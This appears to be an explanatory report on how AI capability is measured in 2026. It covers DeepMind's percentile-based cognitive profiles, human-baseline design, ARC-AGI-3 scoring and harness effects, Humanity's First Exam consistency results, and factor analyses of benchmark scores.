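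Unlike the AGI Score, the list counts control of a body as part of generation and excludes speed, because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections. Burnell and colleagues wanted testers to record speed separately for every faculty.

The Google DeepMind researchers hypothesised that a system with a significant weakness in any one faculty would be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do. This is plausible for planning, since a system that cannot plan will probably struggle with a long project. They acknowledged that experiments still had to demonstrate such links. They also expected the list of faculties to change, because some human abilities may turn out not to matter for machines, and machines already have some abilities that people lack, such as measuring distance by laser.

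### How a percentile works

Burnell and colleagues proposed testing a system on many tasks for each faculty, giving the same tasks to a large sample of people, and charting where the system's results fall among theirs. They recommended that each task isolate one ability, so that a failure can be traced to that ability. They also recommended keeping the test items private and having an independent party audit both the tasks and the results.

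To test memory for plans, for example, a tester could ask people and the system to summarise a long story and type a code word whenever a bridge appears. A second version could use a recording instead of text, because the format can affect scores for reasons unrelated to memory. Even then, a system that omits the code word may have stopped paying attention rather than forgotten the plan. This is a problem of construct validity, or whether a test measures the ability it is named after.

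A system's percentile is the percentage of people in the sample whom it outperforms. If 200 adults take the reasoning tasks and 148 score lower than the system, the system is at the 74th percentile. A 74 in reasoning and a 74 in attention are the same rank among the same people, whereas the OECD's levels have no common unit.

A percentile rank does not measure the amount of ability, however. Suppose people's scores on a faculty follow a bell curve with an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 10. A system that improves from 70 to 80 rises from the 50th percentile to the 84th, while one that improves from 90 to 100 rises only from the 98th to just under the 100th. Percentiles also don't show progress below the human range, because every system that scores lower than the weakest person is at zero.

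Easy tasks cause a different problem. Burnell and colleagues wanted to include them because AI sometimes fails at things people find simple. If 180 of the 200 adults get everything right, a system that also gets everything right outperforms only 20 people, which puts it at the 10th percentile even though nobody did better. Counting each tie as half a win would put it at the 55th. Testers would therefore have to agree on a rule for ties before interpreting the profile.

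They would also have to combine the tasks within a faculty into one score. The simplest way is to average them. Burnell and colleagues suggested that item response theory, a statistical method common in educational testing, might be more robust. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

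where θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and someone one unit above it has a 73% chance. The method assumes that the same questions are hard for everyone. That is roughly true of people who went to similar schools, but a language model may solve an olympiad problem and then miscount the chairs in a photograph. Difficulties estimated from people's answers could therefore misjudge a machine.

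Results also vary because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Burnell and colleagues wanted a margin of error on every score, and Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (2026) later introduced a benchmark that directly measures how consistently a model answers.

They did not compute a total, which would hide the unevenness that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had described. Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) reported that he spoke of "jagged intelligence", in which a model wins a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad but still gets elementary questions wrong.

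### Three profiles and two calculations

Burnell and colleagues described three hypothetical systems:

- one below the sample's median in at least one faculty, which has "significant cognitive weaknesses" and will probably struggle in some real-world situations;
- one above the median in all ten, which will probably do well in many;
- one at the 99th percentile in all ten, which can match almost anyone in the sample in every faculty.

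Google DeepMind's researchers did not call any of the three AGI. They wanted further scrutiny even of a system at the 99th percentile, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

The 99th percentile is hard to measure with a small sample. With 100 people, a system reaches it by outperforming 99 of them, so the result depends on one or two individuals. Suppose that 3% of all adults are better than the system at some faculty. The chance that a random sample of 100 contains at most one of them is 0.97¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.03 × 0.97⁹⁹, or about 19%. In those cases, the study would wrongly place the system at the 99th percentile. Conversely, a system that outperforms exactly 99% of adults would fall short of the 99th percentile in about a quarter of such studies. With 1,000 people, the result would depend on about ten individuals, which is better but still not many.

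Burnell and colleagues considered requiring the system to match the best person in the sample, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. Their illustration of the strongest profile still shows a system above the sample's maximum. In a sample of 100, the two standards differ by one person.

Few people would score above the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were independent, a person's chance would be one half to the tenth power, or 1 in 1,024. The real share is higher because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

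A simple model gives an idea of how much higher. Suppose each person's score on a faculty is the sum of a general part G, shared by all ten faculties, and a specific part S, which is different for each. Suppose also that all eleven parts vary independently and follow the same bell curve centred on zero, so that any two faculties have a correlation of 0.5. A person is above the median in every faculty if all ten values of S are greater than −G. Since −G follows the same bell curve as the values of S, each of the eleven numbers is equally likely to be the smallest, so this happens for one person in eleven.

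In this model, ten in eleven adults would fall below the median in at least one faculty, and so would fit the weakest profile's description of having significant cognitive weaknesses. The typical adult's lowest faculty would be at about the 14th percentile. A machine with a typical adult's abilities would not be above the median in every faculty either.

The phrase "at least 50% of the human sample", which Burnell and colleagues used for the middle profile, is also easy to misread. In the same model, a system exactly at the median in every faculty would beat only one of every eleven people at everything. Another one would beat it at everything, and the other nine would each be better than the system at some faculties and worse at others.

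Holding AI systems to a standard that few individuals meet may be reasonable, because people with a poor memory for faces can choose work that doesn't depend on it, whereas a company may sell the same system for every kind of work. But anyone who wants to know whether a machine is as capable as a person should compare its profile with those of individual people, including their weak points, as well as with ten separate medians.

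### Who takes the tests

Fletcher and Khan observed that vendors' definitions of AGI don't specify whether AI should be compared with the best person at a task, a random person, or an average over everyone. Burnell and colleagues chose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of an American high-school diploma, as their human baseline. They reasoned that real-world work requires knowledge and abilities that people develop through formal education and that usually mature in adulthood.

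The education requirement raises the standard. Suppose a fifth of a country's adults never finished secondary school and would all score below an AI system. If the system scores at the median of the sample, which excludes those adults, it outperforms 60% of all adults in the country. The choice of country also matters, and Burnell and colleagues did not specify one. In the OECD's 2023 survey of adult skills, the average literacy score was 289 in Japan and 258 in the United States. A system that scored 289 would be average in Japan but clearly above average in the United States.

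A representative sample also contains few experts. Burnell and colleagues count legal and medical knowledge as part of memory, but only about one American adult in 200 is a lawyer, so a sample of 1,000 would include about five. A system could reach the 99th percentile on legal questions by outperforming 990 people while all five lawyers did better. *Levels of AGI* compared systems with skilled adults, so the same percentile means less for specialist knowledge under the new method.

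Experts can score much higher than other capable people. On GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions by David Rein and colleagues (2023), specialists in the relevant field got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, although they spent more than half an hour on each question on average and could search the web. The general public is the natural baseline for attention or social perception, but a test of professional knowledge would also need a baseline made up of members of that profession.

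In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025), Kevin Wei and colleagues used a checklist to review 115 studies that had collected human baselines for AI models. They concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to reliably measure differences between human and AI performance. They recommended that researchers plan and report a baseline as carefully as the test of the model.

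Motivation and pay are among the conditions that need reporting. Unlike a model, a person gets tired or bored during a long test and may start clicking at random. If each of the ten faculties had five 20-minute tasks, the full set would take a person almost 17 hours. Testing 1,000 people would cost about $400,000 at the $23.75 an hour that SuperGLUE's designers paid. Testing each faculty on a different group would take less of each person's time, but it would not show how the faculties correlate or how many people are above the median in all ten.

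Testers also have to choose a time limit. A person with ten seconds per question is a poor comparison for a model that reasons for several minutes, while unlimited time gives an advantage to volunteers with more free time. Testers could record scores at several time limits, which would also provide the measure of speed that Burnell and colleagues wanted.

People and the AI system should also have the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools. This rule is hard to enforce online, because participants may consult a chatbot without permission. Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues (2023) estimated that between 33% and 46% of crowd workers had used a language model on a summarising task. Programs that pose as people are also hard to screen out. Sean Westwood (2025) built an AI agent to fill in surveys, and it passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. If AI produced some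 of the answers in the human baseline, the test would partly compare AI with AI. Supervised testing rooms would prevent this, but they cost more and exclude people who live far away.

### The competition to fill the gaps

The scheme also needs benchmarks that do not yet exist. Burnell and colleagues reported large gaps for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. Many good benchmarks for other faculties are public, so a model may have seen the answers in training. The gap for learning is especially serious because it may conceal one of the main weaknesses of today's models, which Hassabis described as "kind of frozen" once developers release them.

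In the blog post *Measuring progress toward AGI*, published the day after the paper's date, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a competition to write the missing tests. Google DeepMind ran it with Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science contests. Entrants had from 17 March to 16 April to design a benchmark for executive functions or one of the four faculties with large gaps, and could try it on a range of leading models. The prizes totalled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries in every category and four grand prizes of $25,000.

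One of the grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test of metacognition, according to Eros Innovation's *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026). Researchers in the company's AI division designed it to measure whether models act on their own uncertainty, for example by declining to answer. They gave eight models mathematics, logic and factual questions and compared each model's stated confidence with what it then did.

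*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by a prizewinner in another category, discusses bets as another way to measure confidence. Suppose a model wins $1 for a right answer, loses $3 for a wrong one and gets nothing for declining. If p is its chance of being right, answering pays p − 3(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p is above 75%. A model that claims to be 60% sure and answers anyway has either misreported its confidence or ignored it. This inference assumes that the model is trying to win as much as possible and is indifferent to risk.

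The same designer and a partner won a prize for executive functions with Turn Bench, a set of simple games with eight variants and 100 scenarios for each. In the farm games, the player can gather resources directly or spend several turns building a farm that produces them, and the goal changes partway through. In one run, Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, spent five days on a farm it could no longer finish in time. It wrote that the decision had been a critical mistake but kept building. In the battle games, the player has to discover which creatures are effective against which opponents, and in some variants these matchups reverse midway.

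All five people who tried the battle games found them trivial. That suggests a real gap between people and the models that failed, but five testers are too few to calculate a percentile. If nearly everyone in a larger sample won every game, ties would also be a problem. The designer doubted that any single wording of the instructions shows a model's best performance, and acknowledged that success at Turn Bench might not carry over to real work.

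Another entry tested planning with staff rotas of 105 to 3,360 slots (*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026*, 2026). A standard optimisation program computes the best possible rota, and each model scored from 0 to 100 according to how close its rota came to the best one.

| Model | Small rotas | Medium rotas | Large rotas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 100.0 | 98.9 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.7 | 85.4 | 31.2 |
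| Gemma 4 31B | 99.9 | 73.9 | 39.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.1 | 53.6 | 47.6 |

The results clearly show where each model's planning begins to fail, and the designer can generate new rotas indefinitely. But the scores compare the models with a perfect rota, not with people. A hospital manager working by hand might score well above or well below 53.8 on the large rotas, so the table cannot show whether any of these models plans at a human level.

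nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reported that users of the forum Hacker News considered another grand-prize entry obviously AI-generated. The article is an opinion piece that also promotes software platforms, and it gives no title for the entry, so the accusation is hard to assess. How an entry was written matters less than whether its tasks measure the intended faculty, which the independent audit Burnell and colleagues called for should establish.

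Researchers have also begun to describe their own systems in terms of the ten faculties. *Gubernaut* (2026) does this for software that regulates a simulated emotional state in AI agents. Its chart of the faculties shows where the software contributes, with measured effects for metacognition and executive functions, but the paper describes this as "not a capability score". In tests of social stress, agents were less reactive with the software than without it in 15 of 16 cases. A cognitive profile in DeepMind's sense would also need scores from a few hundred adults facing the same provocations.

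### The model or the whole system

Burnell and colleagues recommended testing a system as its users receive it, including its instructions, its tools and any other AI systems it can call. Their main reasons were that outsiders may be unable to separate the model from the rest of the product, since developers often do not disclose how it works inside, and that a score for the model alone would not show how the product performs in use. They added that the human brain also has specialised parts, and nobody tests those parts one at a time to decide whether a person is intelligent.

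They acknowledged that this choice makes a model's apparent intelligence depend on its harness, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator. The difference can be large: GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapted harness. Two companies could build products on the same model and get different profiles, and a software update could change either one. Testing only the finished product would also allow a switch system to pass.

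Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet, questions about historical events measure its search ability rather than its memory. Burnell and colleagues wanted test designers to consider this problem for each test, and said that people in the baseline should at least have the same tools as the system.

Giving people and AI systems the same tools makes the comparison fairer, but a memory test no longer measures memory when everyone can search for the answers. The rule also fails when one of the tools is another AI model. Adults who can pass each question to a strong chatbot will mostly submit its answers, so the percentile will compare two ways of using AI.

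Where the tools can be switched off, testers could run each test with and without them and publish both results. Suppose a system is at the 60th percentile for historical facts without search, compared with people working from memory, and at the 97th with search, compared with people who can also search. A museum that wants help answering visitors' letters would look at the result with search, while a researcher who wants to know whether the next model remembers more than this one would need the result without it.

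## Testing what people find easy: ARC-AGI-3 and Humanity's First Exam

Developers usually make a benchmark harder by demanding more expert knowledge, which language models pick up in training. Two tests from 2026 instead use tasks that ordinary people can do without special knowledge. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out an unfamiliar game as efficiently as a person, and Humanity's First Exam tests whether it answers simple questions correctly every time.

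### Learning something new with little practice

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it needed. If one person needs three hands to learn to play a card game well and another needs three hundred to reach the same level, a test of their final skill would give them equal scores, although the first learned much more efficiently.

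Chollet published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, with the paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the test-taker must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. People need about 30 seconds for a typical puzzle. The best entry in a 2020 contest solved about a fifth of the puzzles. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 reached 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second in November 2026.

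Practice may explain part of that progress. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, in its written reasoning, matched numbers to colours exactly as the puzzles do, although its instructions mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colour code. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, concluded that models had probably trained on large numbers of similar puzzles, by accident or by design.

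### A game without instructions

In March 2026 the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn the player presses a key, clicks on a cell or undoes the last move. The grid changes only in response to these actions, so quick reflexes give no advantage. Each game has several levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and the later ones combine rules the player has already discovered.

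The games come with no explanation of the rules or the goal. A model's instructions begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and otherwise cover only how to submit a move. The player has to experiment to find out what the keys do, guess what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. The designers relied on knowledge everyone has, such as that objects persist and collide, and left out letters, numbers and conventions like green for "go". They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs combined.

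Only 25 of the games are public. The other 110 form a held-out test. The foundation made them harder than the public games and deliberately different from them.

To set the human baseline, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to play candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished.

### Counting actions

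The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people. For each level, the foundation uses the median number of actions among the people who completed it as the baseline. It divides the baseline by the system's number of actions and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 100, the ratio is 0.1 and the score for that level is 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last is worth 5/15.

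The table works through an invented game.

| Level | Human baseline (actions) | System (actions) | Level score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 100% | 1/15 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 100% | 2/15 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 3/15 | 12.8 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 4/15 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 40 | Not completed | 0% | 5/15 | 0 |
| Total | | | | | 39.5% |

The system finishes four of the five levels but scores under 40%, because squaring increases the penalty for wasted moves. In official runs the foundation stops a system once it has used five times the baseline number of moves, so a completed level earns at least 4% and an unfinished one earns nothing.

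A score of 100% is a higher standard than a typical player's performance, because the baseline for each level leaves out everyone who got stuck before finishing it. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people in ten finished each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) used the foundation's records of play to estimate that the average tester scored 48%. The standard was even stricter at launch, when the baseline was the second-best of ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

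### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

In the spring of 2026, the leading models could barely play the games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5. The first large jump came in July, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. The Decoder reported that the model had solved five games no model had solved before, four of them at or above human level. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports similar gaps for later models.

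| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The 97.7% figure for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's results page, which does not name the harness but lists the higher score for each of the other three models.

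ARC-AGI-3 no longer separates the best models when they run with their preferred harness, but it still separates smaller ones. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% on it, compared with 89% on ARC-AGI-1.

### What the harness changes

OpenAI had examined the problem in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result. The model reasons privately before each move, and the standard harness discarded that reasoning right after the move. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game again every turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. A single grid has 4,096 cells, so the record had room for about 40 grids at most.

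OpenAI then turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning between moves, and the other summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. But Opus 5's score came from the harder private games, where GPT-5.6 Sol got only 7.8% with the standard harness.

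The adapter that ARC Prize used for GPT-6 Astra has the same two features. With it, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% however much reasoning ARC Prize allowed before each move, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness. Evidently, Astra understood the games well enough to win nearly all of them, and lost most of its points under the standard harness because it failed to keep track of what it had already worked out.

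The two scores therefore measure different things. The standard harness is the better basis for comparing models because it gives every company's model the same plain interface and the model has to decide what to write down. The adapter is closer to the conditions of the human testers, who had no notepad but could remember what they were thinking a moment earlier. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels.

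*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) overstates the role of the software around Astra. The adapter contains no information about the games, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with the same kind of help on easier games. But a harness can supply strategies that a model would otherwise have to find itself. Researchers at Duke University built one using strategies they developed after studying a few of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another, where the strategies didn't fit.

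Chollet took about the same position. The Decoder quoted his response to OpenAI's results, in which he said testers should not use harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings available to every customer, as long as testers reported them along with the cost.

### What a full score leaves open

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to still need fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games. Astra kept compact notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next.

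Counting actions leaves out the computation and earlier practice that go into learning. The best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the human testers earned roughly $13 to $18. As in the I-athlon's tower puzzles, moves that a program tries out privately don't count. The human testers were members of the public, but a company could train a model on many imitation games beforehand. The foundation had warned in its paper that such training would raise scores on ARC-AGI-3 without helping with anything else, and ARC Prize's post on Astra does not report how much the model had done. Chollet's definition requires a test to take that experience into account, which an action count can't do.

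At launch, ARC Prize wrote that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this in September while others were debating whether Astra was AGI. Its reason was that the games are small and closed. The same move in the same position always has the same effect, and every level has a fixed way to win. By contrast, someone starting a new job has to cope with colleagues who change their minds and with goals that nobody has settled.

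A successor, ARC-AGI-4, is due in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will test whether systems can come up with new ideas, not just apply known ones. That may be hard to reconcile with the series' principle of "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026), because few people invent anything on request, though most can learn a small game in ten minutes.

### Simple questions, asked repeatedly

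ARC-AGI-3 barely tests sight, because the models receive each grid as text. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) includes many questions about pictures. It has 544 questions in 20 basic categories, such as counting objects and identifying colours. The name refers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. One picture shows several mugs of coffee, and the question is how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign, and the model has to list the colour of the third letter of each word.

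The questions come in 136 families of four. The group started each family with a seed question that some model had got wrong, and the other three questions are close variants of the seed. A seed had to be easy to explain and solve, close to everyday life, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. The group includes Burnell, lead author of Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles.

The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. A stricter measure counts only consistent success across repeated attempts and across the variants in a question family. The five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning time helped much less with visual questions than with questions about text and symbols, probably because a model that misreads a picture then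 bases its reasoning on that mistake.

### Ceiling and floor

Kelly and colleagues distinguish a model's ceiling, the hardest thing it can do at least some of the time, from its floor, what it does every time. Benchmarks mostly measure the ceiling. The five best models each got every family right at least once. Among 12 representative models, even the weakest did so for 98.5% of families, so a test of ceilings would have shown almost no difference between them. But their consistency scores went as low as 18.6%.

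Systems with the same average score on single tries can also fail in different ways. Suppose two systems each answer 97% of questions correctly. The first always fails the same 3% of questions, while the second has a 3% chance of failing any question on any try. If each question is asked four times, the first gets 97% of the questions right all four times, but the second gets only about 89% (0.97⁴). The first is easier to use because people can learn which questions not to give it.

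Reliability is a separate requirement because a system that has an ability may not use it every time. An electric kettle that switches itself off 97 times in 100 has the ability to do so, but in a household that used it four or five times a day, it would boil dry about once a week. The problem grows when a task has many steps. A system with a 97% chance of success at each step, and no way to correct mistakes, would complete a 16-step task 61% of the time and a 100-step task about 5% of the time. These figures are a worst case, since real systems can often notice and repair errors.

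People also make mistakes, so a score of 86% falls short of human level only if people do better under the same rule. Someone who answers each question correctly 98% of the time would get four in a row right about 92% of the time, which is close to the best model's score. To measure the gap, a tester would have to give people the same families of questions, repeat them on different days, and mark the answers the same way.

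### Picking questions because machines fail them

Humanity's First Exam may exaggerate how far machines still have to go. Suppose a model answers 9,800 of 10,000 everyday questions correctly, and a tester builds a benchmark from the 200 it missed. The model's initial score on the benchmark is zero, although it fails only one everyday question in fifty. If half of the failures were chance slips that the model usually avoids, it will score around 50% the next time without having improved. An equally good model that wasn't used to choose the questions will probably score higher, because its own slips fell on other questions.

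Filtering out questions that models can answer can greatly lower their scores. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) describes how the makers of Humanity's Last Exam gave each submitted question to several models and discarded any that the models answered correctly. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 questions remained, and expert review cut them to 2,500. At launch, the best model scored 8.3%, against about 90% for specialists in their own fields, although models had correctly answered most of the questions that experts submitted to stump them. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) used a milder filter for mathematics, accepting only questions that at most three of its five models could solve.

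This objection applies less to ARC-AGI-3, because the foundation selected games mainly by human performance, dropping those that too few people could finish. It also rejected levels that random play could beat and used early AI attempts to check its designs, but its paper does not describe removing games because a language model had won them.

Looking for failures is still worthwhile, because models would answer nearly all of a random sample of easy questions correctly from the start. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that most of what separates the leading models comes from the small share of items that they still find hard. And a system that regularly misreads clocks fails the requirement to read them, even if a tester found the problem by looking for failures.

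Selected questions can therefore show that a weakness exists, but not how often users will encounter it. The best models get at least 96% of Humanity's First Exam right in a single try, even though the exam grew out of earlier failures, which suggests that they now rarely fail the simplest everyday questions. Comparisons over time also need care. Google reported that models had improved significantly on the exam over six months, and is running a contest until 15 December for everyday questions that today's models still get wrong. Adding these questions to the exam will lower every model's score, even if no model has become worse.

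A tester could measure how often the failures happen by taking a random sample of a few thousand questions that people ask assistants in a normal week, asking the model and a group of people each question several times, and counting the errors of both.

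## Whether test scores predict success at whole jobs

A model that rarely makes mistakes on everyday questions may still be unable to finish a week's work for a client. Separate tests for each requirement are useful to an employer only if they measure different abilities and a system that passes them can combine those abilities on a real job. The evidence that these abilities are separate is weaker than a list of ten faculties suggests, and the evidence about jobs changed a lot during 2026.

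### Six invented models

Factor analysis, the method psychologists used to find the abilities behind intelligence tests, also works on AI scores, with models in place of people. The table shows invented scores for six models on four benchmarks.

| Model | Year | Science | Maths | Coding | Office software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 35 | 30 | 12 | 5 |
| B | 2023 | 15 | 10 | 32 | 25 |
| C | 2024 | 65 | 60 | 42 | 35 |
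| D | 2024 | 45 | 40 | 62 | 55 |
| E | 2025 | 95 | 90 | 72 | 65 |
| F | 2025 | 75 | 70 | 92 | 85 |

Science scores correlate with coding scores at 0.71, mainly because newer models are better at everything. One general factor, here each model's average score, explains 86% of the variation in the table. A smaller factor explains the other 14%, and it separates models that are relatively better at science and maths from those that are relatively better at coding and office software.

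The general factor accounts for 86% of the variation in scores, mostly because the models come from different years. In every year, the model that is better at maths is worse at coding. E and F have the same average, but F is 20 points better with office software, so a buyer choosing between them needs the information in the other 14%.

Real scores are noisier, and small factors can appear by chance. To filter these out, analysts often run the same calculation on a same-sized table of random numbers and keep only the factors that are larger than those from the random table.

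### General ability and "Claudiness"

In 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, separated the data behind its capabilities index, which combines 39 benchmarks, into statistical components. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the largest component explained about half of the variation, and that every benchmark counted positively toward it. The next component was only slightly larger than chance would produce. Models that scored high on it were good at operating a computer and relatively poor at video and very hard maths. A colleague of the analyst recognised this pattern as Anthropic's Claude. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

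Other analyses found an even larger general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts it at 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks, counting the same model at two reasoning settings as two configurations. The largest factor accounted for 79% of the variation, equivalent to 9.5 of the 12 benchmarks. The second accounted for the equivalent of 0.9 of a benchmark, less than the 1.6 that random numbers would have produced.

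In people, one factor typically explains 40% to 60% of the variation in test scores, so AI scores move together more than human scores do. Krakauer found signs that this is changing. On four benchmarks, the largest factor's share fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after models trained to reason at length arrived in late 2024. The later group contained only four models, too few to establish a trend.

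As in the invented table, much of the general factor may reflect models' age and size. On its page about benchmark correlations, Epoch AI reports a median of 0.73 and warns that comparing models released years apart raises such figures. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the general factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the sample was too small to establish that the share really fell. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, concluded that the dominant factor in an older leaderboard was largely a stand-in for model size. The factor disappeared when Kearns used a statistical model in which size could influence abilities and abilities could influence scores.

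Each benchmark still measures something specific to it. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures of ability using more than 4,000 models from that leaderboard. The structure that best predicted held-out answers had one general ability plus a separate ability for each benchmark.

Zhu also asked whether benchmarks built to resemble paid work measure something that other benchmarks don't. Four of the twelve benchmarks were of this kind, including GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional tasks, and they did not form a separate factor. A model's average score on the other eleven benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in its score on a work benchmark. Describing the model by three factors raised this to 81%, but the gain vanished with some prediction methods. The eleven included the other three work benchmarks, which made the prediction easier.

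Epoch AI offered two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. On a task that no developer had prepared for, however, a high average score would be a good sign in the deep world but nearly useless in the contingent one. The existence of "Claudiness" is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced maths.

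Separate tests are still useful when their scores are correlated, just as opticians test both eyes even though people who see well with one usually see well with the other. Factor analysis also misses abilities that don't vary among those tested. In studies of people, these include abilities that every adult has, and in studies of models, they include abilities that every model lacks, such as remembering a customer from last week.

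### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim to

Scores on two benchmarks may also move together because neither benchmark isolates the ability it is supposed to test. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how benchmark designers deal with construct validity. They narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark, and had 29 specialists review those.

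About 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, and that count is generous because it includes papers that merely suggested their design better reflected users' needs. Just 32.4% compared their results with a human baseline, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing scores. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks.

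These percentages are approximate because specialists who reviewed the same paper did not always agree. Agreement between two reviewers averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

A test can mislead even if it contains no mistakes, as one of the review's examples shows. Several benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, an American school mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers chosen to be easy to work with by hand, so a model could do very well on AIME and still make errors on an invoice full of awkward figures.

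### Rating the demands of each question

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, analyzed single questions instead of whole benchmarks. They wrote 18 scales to rate what a question demands, each running from 0 (not needed) to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, one covers how unusual the question is, and one covers how much work it contains. The amount of work matters because ten easy sums marked as a single question are harder to get right than one sum, although they need no more mathematical ability.

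A language model applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. A question about where someone will look for a marble that was moved while they were away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

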